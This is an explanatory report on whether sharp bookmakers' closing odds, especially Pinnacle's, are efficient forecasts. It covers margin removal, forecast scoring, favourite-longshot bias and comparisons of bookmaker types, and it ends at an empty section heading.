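# Whether sharp bookmaker odds are efficient forecasts

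## How odds express forecasts and what efficiency means

A bookmaker takes bets on the possible outcomes of an event. For each outcome it posts a price, called the odds, which sets how much a winning bet pays. Less likely outcomes pay more, so the odds work as a forecast. Anyone can use them to estimate the chance the market gives each team, horse or golfer. These prices are also useful to economists because every bet, unlike a share, has a moment when its value becomes certain. Koning and Zijm (2022) note this in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, citing an older argument by the economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba.

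A sharp bookmaker takes a small cut, accepts large bets from skilled customers and moves its odds quickly in response to their money. The online firm Pinnacle is the usual example. A soft bookmaker serves mainly recreational customers, moves its odds less and restricts people who win. A sharp bookmaker's last odds before an event have a strong reputation as forecasts. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, a study of Italian football, Pitcan (2026) treats them as the best forecast in wide circulation. Judging whether they deserve that reputation, and whether anyone can beat them, requires a way to convert odds into probabilities and then a definition of "efficient".

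### Odds, margin and the break-even rate

Decimal odds are the total paid back per unit staked if the bet wins, including the stake. A €10 bet at odds of 3.00 returns €30 if it wins, a profit of €20, and nothing if it loses. If the outcome has probability *p*, the average return per unit staked is *p* times the odds, so the bet breaks even in the long run when the odds equal 1/*p*. These are called fair odds. Conversely, the implied probability is one divided by the odds, so odds of 3.00 imply a one in three chance.

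Bookmakers offer odds that are worse than fair, because fair odds would earn them nothing. Suppose two equally good tennis players each have odds of 1.95. Each player's implied probability is 1/1.95, or 51.3%, and the two add up to 102.6%. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, since exactly one player will win. The extra 2.6% is the bookmaker's margin, which bettors also call the overround or the vig. A customer must win 51.3% of such bets to break even. For any bet, the break-even rate is the implied probability before the margin is removed.

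The standard American price on an even contest is −110, or 1.909 in decimal form, meaning that the customer risks $110 to win $100. The implied probability of each side is 52.4%, and the margin is 4.8%. A bettor must therefore win 52.4% of bets to break even, compared with 51.3% at odds of 1.95. Someone who wins 52% of even bets gains 1.4% of the money staked at 1.95 but loses 0.7% of it at 1.909.

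People use these words loosely. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, notes that "vig" sometimes means the 4.8% surplus, sometimes the extra 10% that the American customer puts at risk, and sometimes the hold, which is the share of all stakes the bookmaker keeps when its bets balance (4.5% at −110). Karl Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, warns that many online calculators mix up the surplus and the loss rate. If the implied probabilities add up to 1.10, the surplus is 10%, but bettors lose 9.1% of their stakes on average, because 1 − 1/1.10 = 0.091. If they add up to 1.50, the loss is 33%. The difference hardly matters at a sharp bookmaker's small margins. In the tennis example, the surplus is 2.6% and the loss rate is 2.5%.

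### Taking the margin out

When both players have the same odds, each gets a probability of 50%. With uneven odds, the conversion is harder. For example, odds of 1.25 on the favourite and 4.20 on the outsider imply probabilities of 80.0% and 23.8%, which add up to 103.8%. The odds alone don't determine how much of the extra 3.8 percentage points to subtract from each probability.

Four methods give four answers. The last two columns show what each answer implies about a customer's average loss on the two bets.

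| Method | Favourite | Outsider | Loss on favourite | Loss on outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum | 77.1% | 22.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shin | 78.1% | 21.9% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Odds ratio | 78.2% | 21.8% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Power | 78.7% | 21.3% | 1.7% | 10.3% |

The common method is to divide by the sum, which gives 80.0/103.8 = 77.1%. Whelan shows that this is exactly right if the bookmaker built the same percentage loss into every bet on the event, a condition that Thaler and Ziemba named "strong efficiency" and that often fails. Since the 1940s, researchers have found that bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones, first in horse racing and later in football, tennis and other sports. The causes of this favourite-longshot bias are disputed. Where it exists, dividing by the sum makes the favourite's probability too low and the outsider's too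 high, and makes betting look cheaper than it is. If the probabilities in the power method's row are correct, a customer who stakes equal amounts on both sides loses 6.0% on average, not the 3.7% that the usual formula predicts. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* found that realised losses in football and tennis were consistently higher than predicted.

The power method raises both implied probabilities to the power that makes them add up to one, here about 1.076. A power above one shrinks small probabilities by a larger proportion than big ones, so the outsider's 23.8% falls by a tenth and the favourite's 80% by less than a fiftieth. The odds-ratio method first restates each implied probability as the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which is 4 for the favourite and 0.3125 for the outsider. It then divides both ratios by the same number, here 1.118, and converts them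 back into probabilities.

Shin's method comes with a story. Hyun Song Shin, an economist writing in the early 1990s, imagined a bookmaker who knows that a small fraction of the money comes from insiders, people who already know the result. An insider with a winning ticket at long odds is very expensive, so the bookmaker protects itself by cutting long odds more than short ones. The method looks for the insider fraction and the set of probabilities that together would have produced the posted odds. With only two outcomes, it comes to the same thing as subtracting half the surplus from each side, as the R Project's guide to a software package for these conversions notes. (Plain subtraction is no substitute when there are many outcomes. In the guide's six-runner example it gives the two weakest runners negative chances of winning.)

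The insider model does not describe betting well. It assumes that everyone who isn't an insider feels certain of some winner and ignores the odds, and that the bookmaker pays out on average everything it takes in (Whelan, 2024, *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*). But Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 10.7% of sports stakes in Britain and Ireland in 2022. Because the model allows no profit, it attributes any margin to insiders. For two equal players with odds of 1.95 each, it would give an estimate of 2.6% insider money even if nobody had inside information. Across 84,230 football matches, Whelan found a correlation of 0.99 between the estimated insider share and the margin, so the estimate is nearly worthless as a measure of insiders. The formula can still be a decent correction, because it moves probability towards favourites, which is the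 direction the evidence supports.

The choice between methods can decide whether a bet looks good. Suppose a second bookmaker offers 4.50 on the outsider. Dividing by the sum gives the outsider a 22.9% chance and the bettor an expected gain of 3.2% per unit staked, while the power method gives 21.3% and an expected loss of 3.9%. Strumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found the differences large enough to produce contradictory findings in studies that use odds to measure how uncertain a match is. Bookmakers also have no single way of spreading the margin that these methods could reverse. LSports, a firm that supplies odds to bookmakers, offers several ways and recommends the power method in its *Margin Methods Overview*.

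The choice of method for removing the margin matters less when the margin is small. In one football match from the R Project guide, with a margin of 2.1%, the home team's probability is 23.3% by division and 23.1% by the power method. In another, with a margin of 6.3%, the figures are 45.9% and 46.7%. Sharp bookmakers' smaller margins are therefore one practical reason researchers prefer their odds as a benchmark.

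### Scoring a forecast

Finding out which method gives better probabilities, or whether a model forecasts better than the market, requires a way to grade probabilities against results. In the first of those two football matches, the odds were 4.20 on the home team, 3.70 on the draw and 1.95 on the away team. Dividing the inverse of each by the sum of the inverses gives probabilities of 23.3%, 26.5% and 50.2%.

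The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counting the actual result as 1 and the others as 0. If the away team wins, the score is 0.233² + 0.265² + (1 − 0.502)², or 0.372. If the home team wins, it is 0.910. A forecaster who gives every result one chance in three always gets 0.667. The log score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. It is 0.689 for an away win and 1.456 for a home win, while the forecaster who gives equal chances always gets 1.099. Lower is better on both scores, but the log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, since a forecaster who calls the actual result impossible gets an infinite penalty.

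A bolder forecaster says 15%, 20% and 65%. If the away team wins, this forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.185, but if the home team wins, gets a much worse one, 1.185. We can't tell from one match who is right. But if the odds-based probabilities are the true ones, the bold forecaster would average 0.656 over many such matches, and the odds would average 0.623. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than their honest probabilities.

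Real differences between forecasters are small. Pitcan scored four forecasts on 2,660 matches in Serie A, the top Italian league, from 2019–20 to 2025–26. The market forecast used Pinnacle's closing odds where available, with the margin removed by Shin's method. The model used past goals, and the base rate was the past frequency of home wins, draws and away wins.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
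|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.5717 | 0.9620 |
| Goals model | 0.5862 | 0.9858 |
| Base rate | 0.6574 | 1.0846 |
| One third each | 0.6667 | 1.0986 |

Football is so unpredictable that the best forecast in the table has a Brier score only about a seventh lower than that of a forecast made knowing nothing. A fairly standard model achieves five-sixths of the market's improvement over the base rate, and the argument over efficiency is about the remaining sixth. Pitcan's preferred measure is the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but takes account of the order of the results. It penalises a confident forecast of a home win more if the away team wins than if the match is drawn. It ranks the forecasts in the same order as the Brier score does.

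Researchers can use such a score to compare ways of removing the margin. The largest recent test is by Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, on 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers. Division by the sum had the worst log loss at all five. The power method did best at Bet365 and William Hill, and their new method, which lowers every implied probability by the same number of standard errors, did best at the other three. The differences were tiny. They were smallest at Pinnacle, where division scored 1.00449 and the best method 1.00428, and six times as large at Interwetten, a traditional bookmaker. Goto and colleagues also estimated which power, followed by rescaling, would best have corrected each bookmaker's odds. A power of 1 would mean no favourite-longshot bias. They got 1.06 for Pinnacle and between 1.08 and 1.15 for the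 others, so Pinnacle's odds also show the bias, but less of it.

The log-loss gap between Pitcan's model and the market is more than a hundred times the gap between the worst and best methods at Pinnacle. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing between reasonable methods won't change whether a model beats a sharp bookmaker on average accuracy. The choice can still matter for individual bets on outsiders, as the 4.50 example showed.

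Every method in the test that corrects for the bias tended to predict too few draws, while plain division got the number about right. A draw is usually a fairly unlikely result, so the corrections lower its probability, apparently when they shouldn't. Results also vary by league. Koning and Zijm tested Bet365's odds on home wins over eighteen seasons. In the English Premier League, once they allowed for recent form and the day of the week, plain division failed their test for bias and Shin's probabilities passed, though not comfortably (the p-value was 0.035 against a threshold of 0.01). In Spain's La Liga both failed, because home favourites won more often than either method predicted. In two earlier comparisons that they cite, one covering tennis, horses and greyhounds, Shin's method also did better than division. Nobody has found a method that is best in every case, but dividing by the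 sum does worse than the alternatives fairly consistently.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

A bookmaker's first odds on an event are called the opening odds, and the last before it starts are the closing odds. The two can differ widely. Before one round of a 2020 golf tournament, Pinnacle's early odds gave Christiaan Bezuidenhout a 60.5% chance of beating Sam Burns, and its last odds gave him 50.1%, according to data collected by the golf statistics site Data Golf, with the bookmaker's margin removed. Closing odds have had more time to reflect team news, weather and the bets of well-informed customers. Any claim that odds are efficient is therefore incomplete without the time they were taken, and the strongest claims are about closing odds.

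Writers use "efficient" for at least three properties of odds. Odds are calibrated if, with the margin removed, results priced at 60% occur about 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They are unimprovable if no public information would make the probabilities more accurate. They are unbeatable if no betting strategy makes a long-run profit after paying the margin.

Calibration is the easiest property to check and the least informative. The base rate in Pitcan's table is well calibrated, even though it takes no account of which teams are playing. For home wins, its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies, on average, than the market's were. The goals model was also better calibrated than the market on home wins, but its forecasts were worse overall. In an example from Data Golf, suppose that half of all golfers priced at 60% really win 58% of the time and the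 other half 62%. One bookmaker prices each group correctly, and another gives everybody 60%. The two look identical on a chart of stated probability against observed frequency, though the first is the better forecaster. Calibration has the same limitation when we compare one market's prices at different times. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026), basketball prices on the prediction market Kalshi were close to calibrated both a day before the game and at the close, so the study had to compare forecast errors directly to see what the last day had added.

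One way to test whether odds can be improved is to combine them with another forecast. Pitcan blended the market's probabilities with those of a model based on past goals, and found the weight on the model, between zero and one, that gave the lowest log loss. A model that forecasts worse than the market can still get a positive weight if it contains information the market missed, but the best weight was exactly zero. A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 0.35 when blended with the goals model, so it contained information that goals alone lack. It also got zero when blended with the market. This is good evidence that the closing odds already reflected past goals and shots. It can't show that they reflected all public information, because neither model included injuries, suspensions or transfers, which is where Pitcan expects any remaining advantage to lie.

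Unimprovable odds must be calibrated, because anyone could use public past results to correct a steady error. They must also be unbeatable for people with only public information, as long as the bookmaker takes some margin on every outcome. But odds that are calibrated or unbeatable can still be improvable.

Odds can be miscalibrated and still unbeatable. Suppose a bookmaker offers the American price of 1.909 on both sides of many contests, and the home side wins 52% of them. The odds imply 50%, an error that anyone who kept records for long enough could discover. Yet backing every home side returns 0.52 × 1.909, or 0.993 per unit staked, a loss of 0.7%, because the bookmaker's margin outweighs the error. At 1.95, the same error would give the bettor a profit of 1.4%. A sharp bookmaker, with its low margins, therefore has less room for mistakes than a soft one, and a finding that nobody can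 profit from high-margin odds is rather weak evidence that they are accurate.

Odds can also be both calibrated and beatable. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 matches, each side has odds of 1.95. The home side's true chance of winning is 55% in half the matches and 45% in the other half. Home sides win about 500 matches, in line with the 50% chance the odds imply. But a bettor who can tell the two groups apart can back the stronger side in each match, win 55% of the bets and earn 7.3% on the money staked. If the true chances were 51% and 49%, the odds would still be calibrated and the same knowledge would still improve the forecast, but a bettor using it would lose about half a percent of the money staked.

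Data Golf argues from experience that a bettor needs a model that improves on the odds by enough to cover the margin. Even a model that forecasts worse than the odds on its own can do this if it uses information the odds don't reflect. Whelan (2026) tells students in *Basics of Betting Markets* that a bettor can do better only by judging probabilities better than the bookmaker or by choosing bets with lower margins.

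It takes many bets to test whether odds can be beaten, because luck affects results more than skill does in small samples. Data Golf simulated bettors who picked golfers at random against Pinnacle's odds, with an expected loss of about 3.7%. After 100 bets, 36% of them were ahead. The share fell to 12% after 1,000 bets and 0.3% after 5,000. A profit over a few hundred bets is therefore weak evidence that a strategy works, especially if its inventor tried several others first.

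## Pinnacle and the Asian bookmakers compared with traditional ones

Pinnacle started taking bets online in 1998, when other internet bookmakers attracted customers with bonuses and offered the standard odds of 1.909 on each side of an even contest. Pinnacle offered no bonuses, but its odds were about 1.95. At those odds, a bookmaker with balanced bets needs almost twice as much betting to earn the same amount. Skilled bettors can supply that volume because they stake large sums and go wherever the odds are slightly better. They also tend to win, so most bookmakers would rather not take their bets.

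### Pinnacle's business model

In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues quote Pinnacle's explanation of its "Winners Welcome" policy. Pinnacle promised not to limit or close the accounts of successful bettors. It said it cared only about volume, whether or not the customers behind it were profitable, and that it needed skilled customers to make its odds more accurate because "we do not take positions". It added that its traders managed odds, not players.

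The study put Pinnacle's margin on football results at about 2% in 2012–13. Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2020), in *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market*, found an average margin of 4.8% for the English Premier League across 51 bookmakers between 2010 and 2018, and 7.2% for League Two, three divisions lower.

The policy was still in place in late 2026. iGamingFirms' *Sharpest Sportsbooks* (2026), a trade comparison based on operators' own pages in November, reports that Pinnacle calls itself one of the few online bookmakers that welcome arbitrage betting. Arbitrage bettors back every outcome at different bookmakers, at odds that together guarantee a profit, and most firms try to get rid of them. Pinnacle now lists a licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, and does not accept residents of the United States. In October 2026 it stopped taking bets through its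 Swedish site.

Some details come from sources with an interest in the company. Pinnacle's head of commercial, Phil Kornyshev, said on the podcast 15 Minute Mastery that it proactively raises customers' limits to keep high-stakes bettors. A promotional article in Complete Sports gives maximum bets of about $50,000 to $100,000 on a regular-season NFL game and up to $500,000 on a World Cup match. Such sources are better evidence of what the policy is than of how strictly Pinnacle follows it. Pinnacle's odds could also become less accurate even if the policy stayed the same. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle* raises doubts about the accuracy of its closing odds since the 2023–24 season.

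Whelan (2026) gives a more independent description in *Information and Market Structure*. He writes that sharp bookmakers open with a price from their own models, accept only fairly small bets at first, and raise the limits as the odds settle. They move the odds quickly if informed customers all bet the same way. They keep records on every customer and use them to decide how far to move the odds, while soft bookmakers use similar records to decide whom to restrict. Sharp bookmakers welcome winners but limit how much they can bet at any given time.

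### How a low margin limits errors

At odds of 1.95 on both sides of a match, a bettor must win 51.3% of bets to break even. If the home team's true chance is between 48.7% and 51.3%, neither bet makes money in the long run, so the odds can be wrong without giving anyone a profitable bet. At odds of 1.909, the range is wider, from 47.6% to 52.4%.

The width of the range, in percentage points, equals the margin, and this also holds with three outcomes. In the earlier football match, with odds of 4.20 on the home team, 3.70 on the draw and 1.95 on the visitors, the margin is 2.1%. If the home team's chance were above 23.8%, backing it would be profitable. If its chance were below 21.7%, the other two results would together be more likely than their odds imply, and at least one of them would be worth backing. If the bookmaker shortened the odds on the draw and the visitors until the margin reached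 6%, the home team's chance could be as low as 17.8% before anyone had a profitable bet. That error is large relative to an outsider's chance of winning, so a high margin leaves plenty of room for a favourite-longshot bias that nobody can exploit.

A low margin makes more pricing errors profitable to bet on, but this helps correct them only if skilled bettors are looking for them and can get their bets accepted, and the bookmaker responds to those bets. Bettors also have no incentive to correct errors too small to overcome the margin. If a team's true chance of winning is 51% and its odds are 1.95, a bettor who knows this has no reason to back the team, so the bookmaker won't learn about the error from that bettor.

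### Learning from bets

The second mechanism works through the bookmaker's estimate. Suppose a team's chance of winning is either 52% or 48%, and the bookmaker considers the two equally likely. It therefore estimates the chance at 50% and offers odds of 1.95 on each side. Three bettors study the match independently. Each identifies the stronger side 60% of the time, and all three back the team.

If the true chance is 52%, the probability that all three back the team is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If it is 48%, all three must have made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The first possibility is now 3.375 times as likely as the second, so its probability has risen from 50% to 77.1%. The bookmaker's new estimate of the team's chance is 0.771 × 52% + 0.229 × 48%, or 51.1%.

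At the same margin, the three rather unreliable opinions shift the odds to about 1.91 on the team and 1.99 on its opponent. Someone who knew that the team's chance was 52% would have gained 1.4% on average by betting at 1.95, but would lose money on average at 1.91.

The result depends on what the bookmaker knows about its customers. If people choose sides at random, a thousand bets on the team give no information about its chances, and the estimate should stay at 50%. If the three bets come from one syndicate using three accounts, they reflect one opinion and should move the estimate only to 50.4%. A bookmaker that counted them separately would move its odds too far.

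A bookmaker can get useful information from customers who lose money. In this example, a bettor who picks the stronger side 60% of the time wins 50.4% of bets, below the 51.3% needed to break even at odds of 1.95, and loses 1.7% of the money staked. To break even, the bettor would have to pick the stronger side 82% of the time.

A bookmaker learns from the bets of customers who win, and low early limits reduce what it loses to them. A bettor who knows that the team's chance is 52% gains €14 on average from a €1,000 bet at 1.95. If the bookmaker had accepted €50,000 at the same odds, it would have lost €700 on average. Whelan says that sharp bookmakers "buy" information in this way. The information is worth most to a firm that takes very large bets later, when even a small error in the odds would be expensive.

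A standard economic model of the problem, published by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in 1985, describes a share dealer who must quote a buying price and a selling price without knowing whether the next customer is better informed. People with good news about the company tend to buy, so a dealer who sells at the current best estimate of the shares' value will lose money to them. The selling price has to equal the estimate the dealer would hold after learning that somebody wants to buy, and the buying price is correspondingly lower. Each trade moves the estimate, and the dealer quotes new prices around it.

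In the football example, a bookmaker with no costs and no profit would base the team's odds on its chance of winning given that the next customer backs it. If every customer identifies the stronger side 60% of the time, that chance is 50.4%, and the odds are 1.984. By the same reasoning, the odds on the other side are also 1.984, which gives a margin of 0.8% purely to cover losses to better-informed customers. If every customer knew the truth, the odds would be 1.923 and the margin 4%. If one in ten knew it and the rest chose at random, the margin would be only 0.4%.

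The model implies that, other things being equal, a bookmaker with better-informed customers needs a higher margin. Yet Pinnacle accepts the best-informed customers and has one of the lowest margins. One explanation is that traders in the original model are anonymous and the dealer treats them all alike, while a bookmaker can see a customer's betting record and keep stakes small while its odds are uncertain. Another is that much of a traditional bookmaker's margin is unrelated to informed customers. It pays for shops, advertising and bonuses, and Whelan argues that weak competition keeps it high, since the median bettor has only two active accounts.

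Uninformed customers may also cover a bookmaker's losses to informed ones. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, tested this sort of model on 41.6 million trades at Kalshi, the American prediction market. Informed trading moved prices more in markets about a single name, such as one company, than in broad ones. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider in the single-name markets, and dealers earned twice as much per contract in them. Other traders bought "yes" too often in markets that mostly ended in "no", and their losses more than covered the dealers' losses to informed traders.

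If the odds were perfectly accurate, nobody would pay for the data, computing and labour needed to look for information they lack. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument about financial markets in 1980. Prices have to be wrong often enough for research to be profitable. A bookmaker's errors must also be large enough to cover its margin, so bettors can profit from smaller errors when the margin is low.

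### Following informed money or balancing the books

Many people believe that bookmakers move their odds until the money on each side guarantees a profit. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a tennis match where customers have staked €800 on Aryna Sabalenka and €200 on Emma Raducanu. If the bookmaker offers odds of 1.1875 on Sabalenka and 4.75 on Raducanu, it pays out €950 and keeps €50 whoever wins.

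Once the margin is removed, these odds imply an 80% chance for Sabalenka only because she attracted 80% of the money. If her true chance is 70%, a bet on Raducanu at 4.75 gains 42.5% on average. A bookmaker that only balances its books would therefore copy its customers' mistakes, such as a preference for famous players.

Skilled bettors can correct the error if the bookmaker accepts their bets. In this example, another €143 on Raducanu would bring Sabalenka's share of the money down to 70%. Balancing can produce accurate odds when skilled bettors stake enough to outweigh everyone else, so it is a more plausible method for a bookmaker that accepts professional bettors than for one that excludes them.

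Most of the direct evidence comes from other kinds of bookmaker, and it counts against the idea that bookmakers balance their books. The economist Koleman Strumpf studied illegal bookmakers' records that Brooklyn prosecutors had made public. One large operator often won or lost $100,000 in a day on half a million dollars of bets. Another study that Whelan cites used a German bookmaker's data on bets that football matches would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. About 80% of the money was on more goals, since few people enjoy hoping for a low score. The bookmaker didn't shift its odds to discourage those bets, and both sides had the same average return. If it had balanced its books, people betting on fewer goals would have got much better odds. Steven Levitt, whose theory of bookmaker pricing starts from similarly lopsided betting on American football, also concluded that bookmakers seek profit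 and accept the risk.

In Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth*, co-author Tadgh Hegarty, an experienced bookmaker, denies that firms cut odds just to balance the money across outcomes. He says they aim for the highest average profit over all bets.

It is harder to say what Pinnacle does. Its statement "We do not take positions" sounds like balancing, and Grant and colleagues classify the firm as a "book-balancer" partly because of such statements. But a bookmaker that gives more weight to some customers' bets will often end up with unbalanced books. Suppose that, in a match that can't be drawn, casual bettors stake €5,000 on a popular home team at 1.95, and one customer with an excellent record stakes €2,000 on the visitors, also at 1.95. To balance its books, the bookmaker should offer worse odds on the home team, but to follow the better information, it should offer worse odds on the visitors.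 If it follows the information, it keeps a position on the visitors, which is a good one if the skilled customer is right. On the bets already placed, it would lose €2,750 if the home team wins and gain €3,100 if the visitors do.

Several accounts suggest that sharp bookmakers do weigh bets in this way. Whelan writes that "not all money is equally informative" to them. *Complete Sports* quotes Pinnacle's trading director, Marco Blume, calling skilled bettors "a source of information" and warning that the business is unsuitable for anyone who can't handle losing days or weeks. A firm with balanced books wouldn't have losing weeks. Antonino De Rosa, who used to trade in-game basketball odds for Pinnacle, said in his episode of The Smart Betting Club Podcast that his advantage came from predicting people's behavior, not from knowing more about the sport.

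Pinnacle's statement makes more sense if it means that the firm doesn't stick to its own opinion against informed customers. Pinnacle could then still owe far more on one result than on another. This is an inference, since Pinnacle doesn't publish how much customers have staked on each side.

The large Asian bookmakers may come closer to balancing their books. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market*, a study of one of them, SBOBet, describes the firm as the top of a pyramid. Local bookmakers collect small bets from the public and pass some of the risk up to SBOBet, so one very large bet can represent thousands of small ones. The economist David Forrest, cited in the study, doubts that a firm in this position can always tell whether a large bet comes from a professional, a smaller bookmaker or someone with inside knowledge. He thinks the odds probably fall further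 when the firm does recognise the bettor as skilled. SBOBet publishes the largest stake it will take on each outcome, which suggests that it cares less than other firms about who is betting.

### How the two types performed on the same matches

Grant and colleagues compared both types of bookmaker in six football leagues (England, Germany, Italy, Spain, France and the Dutch Eredivisie). Their "position-takers" were the British firms Ladbrokes, William Hill, Bet365 and Stan James, and the other group was Pinnacle and the Asian-facing bookmakers SBOBet and 188Bet. They chose the groups after consulting bettors and looking at how the firms operated, so the choice of groups partly explains the contrast in behaviour, but not any difference in the accuracy of the odds.

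SBOBet changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes. Over 2,132 matches in the 2012–13 season, the researchers recorded both bookmakers' odds at intervals during the last 24 hours before kick-off. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, or 5.4 times per match, and Ladbrokes' 12.4% of the time, or 0.8 times per match. Even between eight and four hours before kick-off, when Ladbrokes was most active, it changed its odds in 22% of cases and SBOBet in 86%.

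The researchers measured accuracy on 6,396 matches from the 2010–11 to 2012–13 seasons, using odds from the last two hours before kick-off. They removed the margin by division and then, as Goto and colleagues did later, looked for the power that would best have corrected each bookmaker's probabilities. This power is called the bias coefficient. A value of 1 means no favourite-longshot bias, and a higher value means that the odds understate favourites' chances of winning.

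| Bookmaker | Type | Bias coefficient | Fit (pseudo-R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinnacle | Book-balancer | 1.008 | 0.1114 |
| 188Bet | Book-balancer | 1.041 | 0.1113 |
| Bet365 | Position-taker | 1.056 | 0.1106 |
| William Hill | Position-taker | 1.061 | 0.1101 |
| Ladbrokes | Position-taker | 1.074 | 0.1085 |
| SBOBet | Book-balancer | 1.078 | 0.1106 |

In a match where the odds imply 70% for the favourite, 20% for the draw and 10% for the outsider, a coefficient of 1.078 corrects the favourite to 72.4% and the outsider to 8.9%. Pinnacle's coefficient of 1.008 corrects them only to 70.3% and 9.9%.

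Pinnacle's result doesn't prove that its odds were unbiased. The standard error was 0.029, so the data are consistent with any coefficient from about 0.95 to 1.065, a range that just includes the 1.06 Goto and colleagues found for Pinnacle. Pinnacle's ranking as the least biased of the six bookmakers is more certain than its exact coefficient, because all six priced the same matches and a lucky run for favourites would have raised all their coefficients together. Goto and colleagues also found the least bias at Pinnacle.

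The fit column shows how well the odds predicted results after this correction, with higher numbers being better. Pinnacle ranked first by a small margin. If the baseline is a forecast that gives each result one chance in three, as is usual for this model, the figures correspond to a log loss of about 0.976 for Pinnacle and 0.979 for Ladbrokes. This gap is less than a seventh of the gap between the market and Pitcan's goals model in Serie A. A traditional bookmaker of the early 2010s therefore forecast slightly worse than Pinnacle but far better than a fairly standard statistical model.

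SBOBet is the most useful case for separating the possible causes. It changed its odds constantly and accepted large bets from skilled customers, yet it had the strongest favourite-longshot bias of the six, and after correction its odds were no more accurate than Bet365's. Moving quickly and accepting informed bets were evidently not enough. SBOBet did not have a low margin on the home-draw-away market. The Asian bookmakers charged 5% to 6% there, but about 2% on the Asian handicap, in which an adjustment to one team's score leaves only two sides to bet on. Pinnacle charged about 2% on both. The later study of SBOBet measured an even higher margin on match results, 7.3% a day before kick-off and 6.4% at the end, not far below the 7.7% at Ladbrokes.

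With a margin of that size, skilled bettors had little reason to correct SBOBet's match odds when they could bet on the same match more cheaply on the Asian handicap. Grant and colleagues suspect that the pricing was deliberate, because bad odds on outsiders would push their backers into the handicap market, where their bets would help the bookmaker balance its books. The pattern still existed on at least one match in August 2026. OddsPapi's *Why Sharps Bet Asian Handicap* (2026), a post from a firm that sells odds data, found that SBOBet's margin on the result of Everton against Crystal Palace was 10.25%, the highest among fifteen bookmakers, while its margin on the handicap was 3.12%, the lowest.

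The margin can't fully explain the differences between bookmakers. 188Bet also charged more on match results than on handicaps, but its bias was about half of SBOBet's and its fit was almost as good as Pinnacle's. Six bookmakers are too few to establish the relationship. There is, however, a theoretical reason to expect the bias where competition is weak. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, show that when people disagree about the probabilities, those who back outsiders react less to the odds than those who back favourites. A bookmaker without strong competitors can therefore take more from those bettors than it could if several firms were competing for price-conscious customers.

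Elaad and colleagues separately tested SBOBet, Pinnacle and eleven other bookmakers on 12,855 English league matches from 2010 to 2018. For each bookmaker, they checked whether the other twelve firms' odds could predict its forecasting errors, which would mean it had ignored public information. The other firms' odds explained 0.11% of the variation in SBOBet's errors, the highest figure for any bookmaker, compared with 0.07% for William Hill and 0.01% for Pinnacle. These amounts are all tiny, though the effect was statistically significant even for Pinnacle. The figure for Bet365, a soft bookmaker, was also 0.01%, so by this test its odds captured the information in other firms' odds as well as Pinnacle's did.

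By copying or buying odds, a soft bookmaker can benefit from skilled bettors' knowledge without having to pay their winnings, but it does so with a delay and depends on another firm to accept their bets. The follow-up to Grant's study tested whether SBOBet and Ladbrokes followed each other's odds on favourites. The two firms' earlier odds explained 8.75% of the variation in Ladbrokes' next change, but only 0.2% of the variation in SBOBet's. Ladbrokes' closing odds also depended on SBOBet's odds from the day before, while SBOBet's closing odds did not depend significantly on Ladbrokes' earlier odds. Paris Smith, then Pinnacle's chief executive, told SBC News (2021) that the firm had "seen too much line copying action" and had decided to sell its trading services to other bookmakers.

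### Who was wrong when the odds disagreed

Sometimes the two types of bookmaker disagreed by enough to create an apparent arbitrage. If one firm offers 2.10 on a player and another offers 1.95 on the opponent, the implied probabilities add to only 98.9%, and a bettor who divides the stakes correctly makes 1.1% whoever wins. Grant and colleagues searched for these arbitrages across seven bookmakers, including combinations of match-result and Asian-handicap bets. Their program collected the odds from all the firms within 30 seconds of each other, because odds that are a few minutes old can make an arbitrage appear to exist when it never did.

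They found an opportunity in 545 of the 2,132 matches, or about one in four, with an average guaranteed profit of 1.38%. Without one firm, Stan James, the number fell below 300. In 84% of cases, the best odds on the favourite came from one type of bookmaker and the best odds on the outsider from the other. About half of all cases combined a traditional bookmaker's odds on the favourite with a book-balancer's odds on the outsider.

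An arbitrage shows that two bookmakers disagree, but not which one is wrong, so the researchers tracked the bets on each side separately. A dollar staked on every bet at the traditional bookmakers made an average profit of 16 cents. More than half of that came from 55 bets at odds above 5, which were unusually lucky. When the researchers repeated the calculation with smaller stakes at longer odds, to reduce the effect of luck with outsiders, the profit was 4% of the money staked. The bets at Pinnacle and the Asian firms lost 4.7%.

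A loss of that size is roughly what a customer would expect from betting at random with those firms, given their margins. When another bookmaker offered much better odds on the other side, that was no evidence that their odds were wrong. The errors were at the traditional bookmakers, which had either reacted too slowly or chosen to offer generous odds on popular teams to attract customers. This supports Pinnacle's claim that it needn't worry about whether a customer is an arbitrage bettor, because such a customer's bets with Pinnacle lose about as much as anyone else's.

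Someone who backed only the traditional bookmakers' outlying odds made about 4% on average. Covering every result guaranteed a profit but reduced it to 1.3%. Both approaches relied on bookmakers that restrict customers who win, so few people could have made these profits for long.

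## American point spreads and the money that moves them

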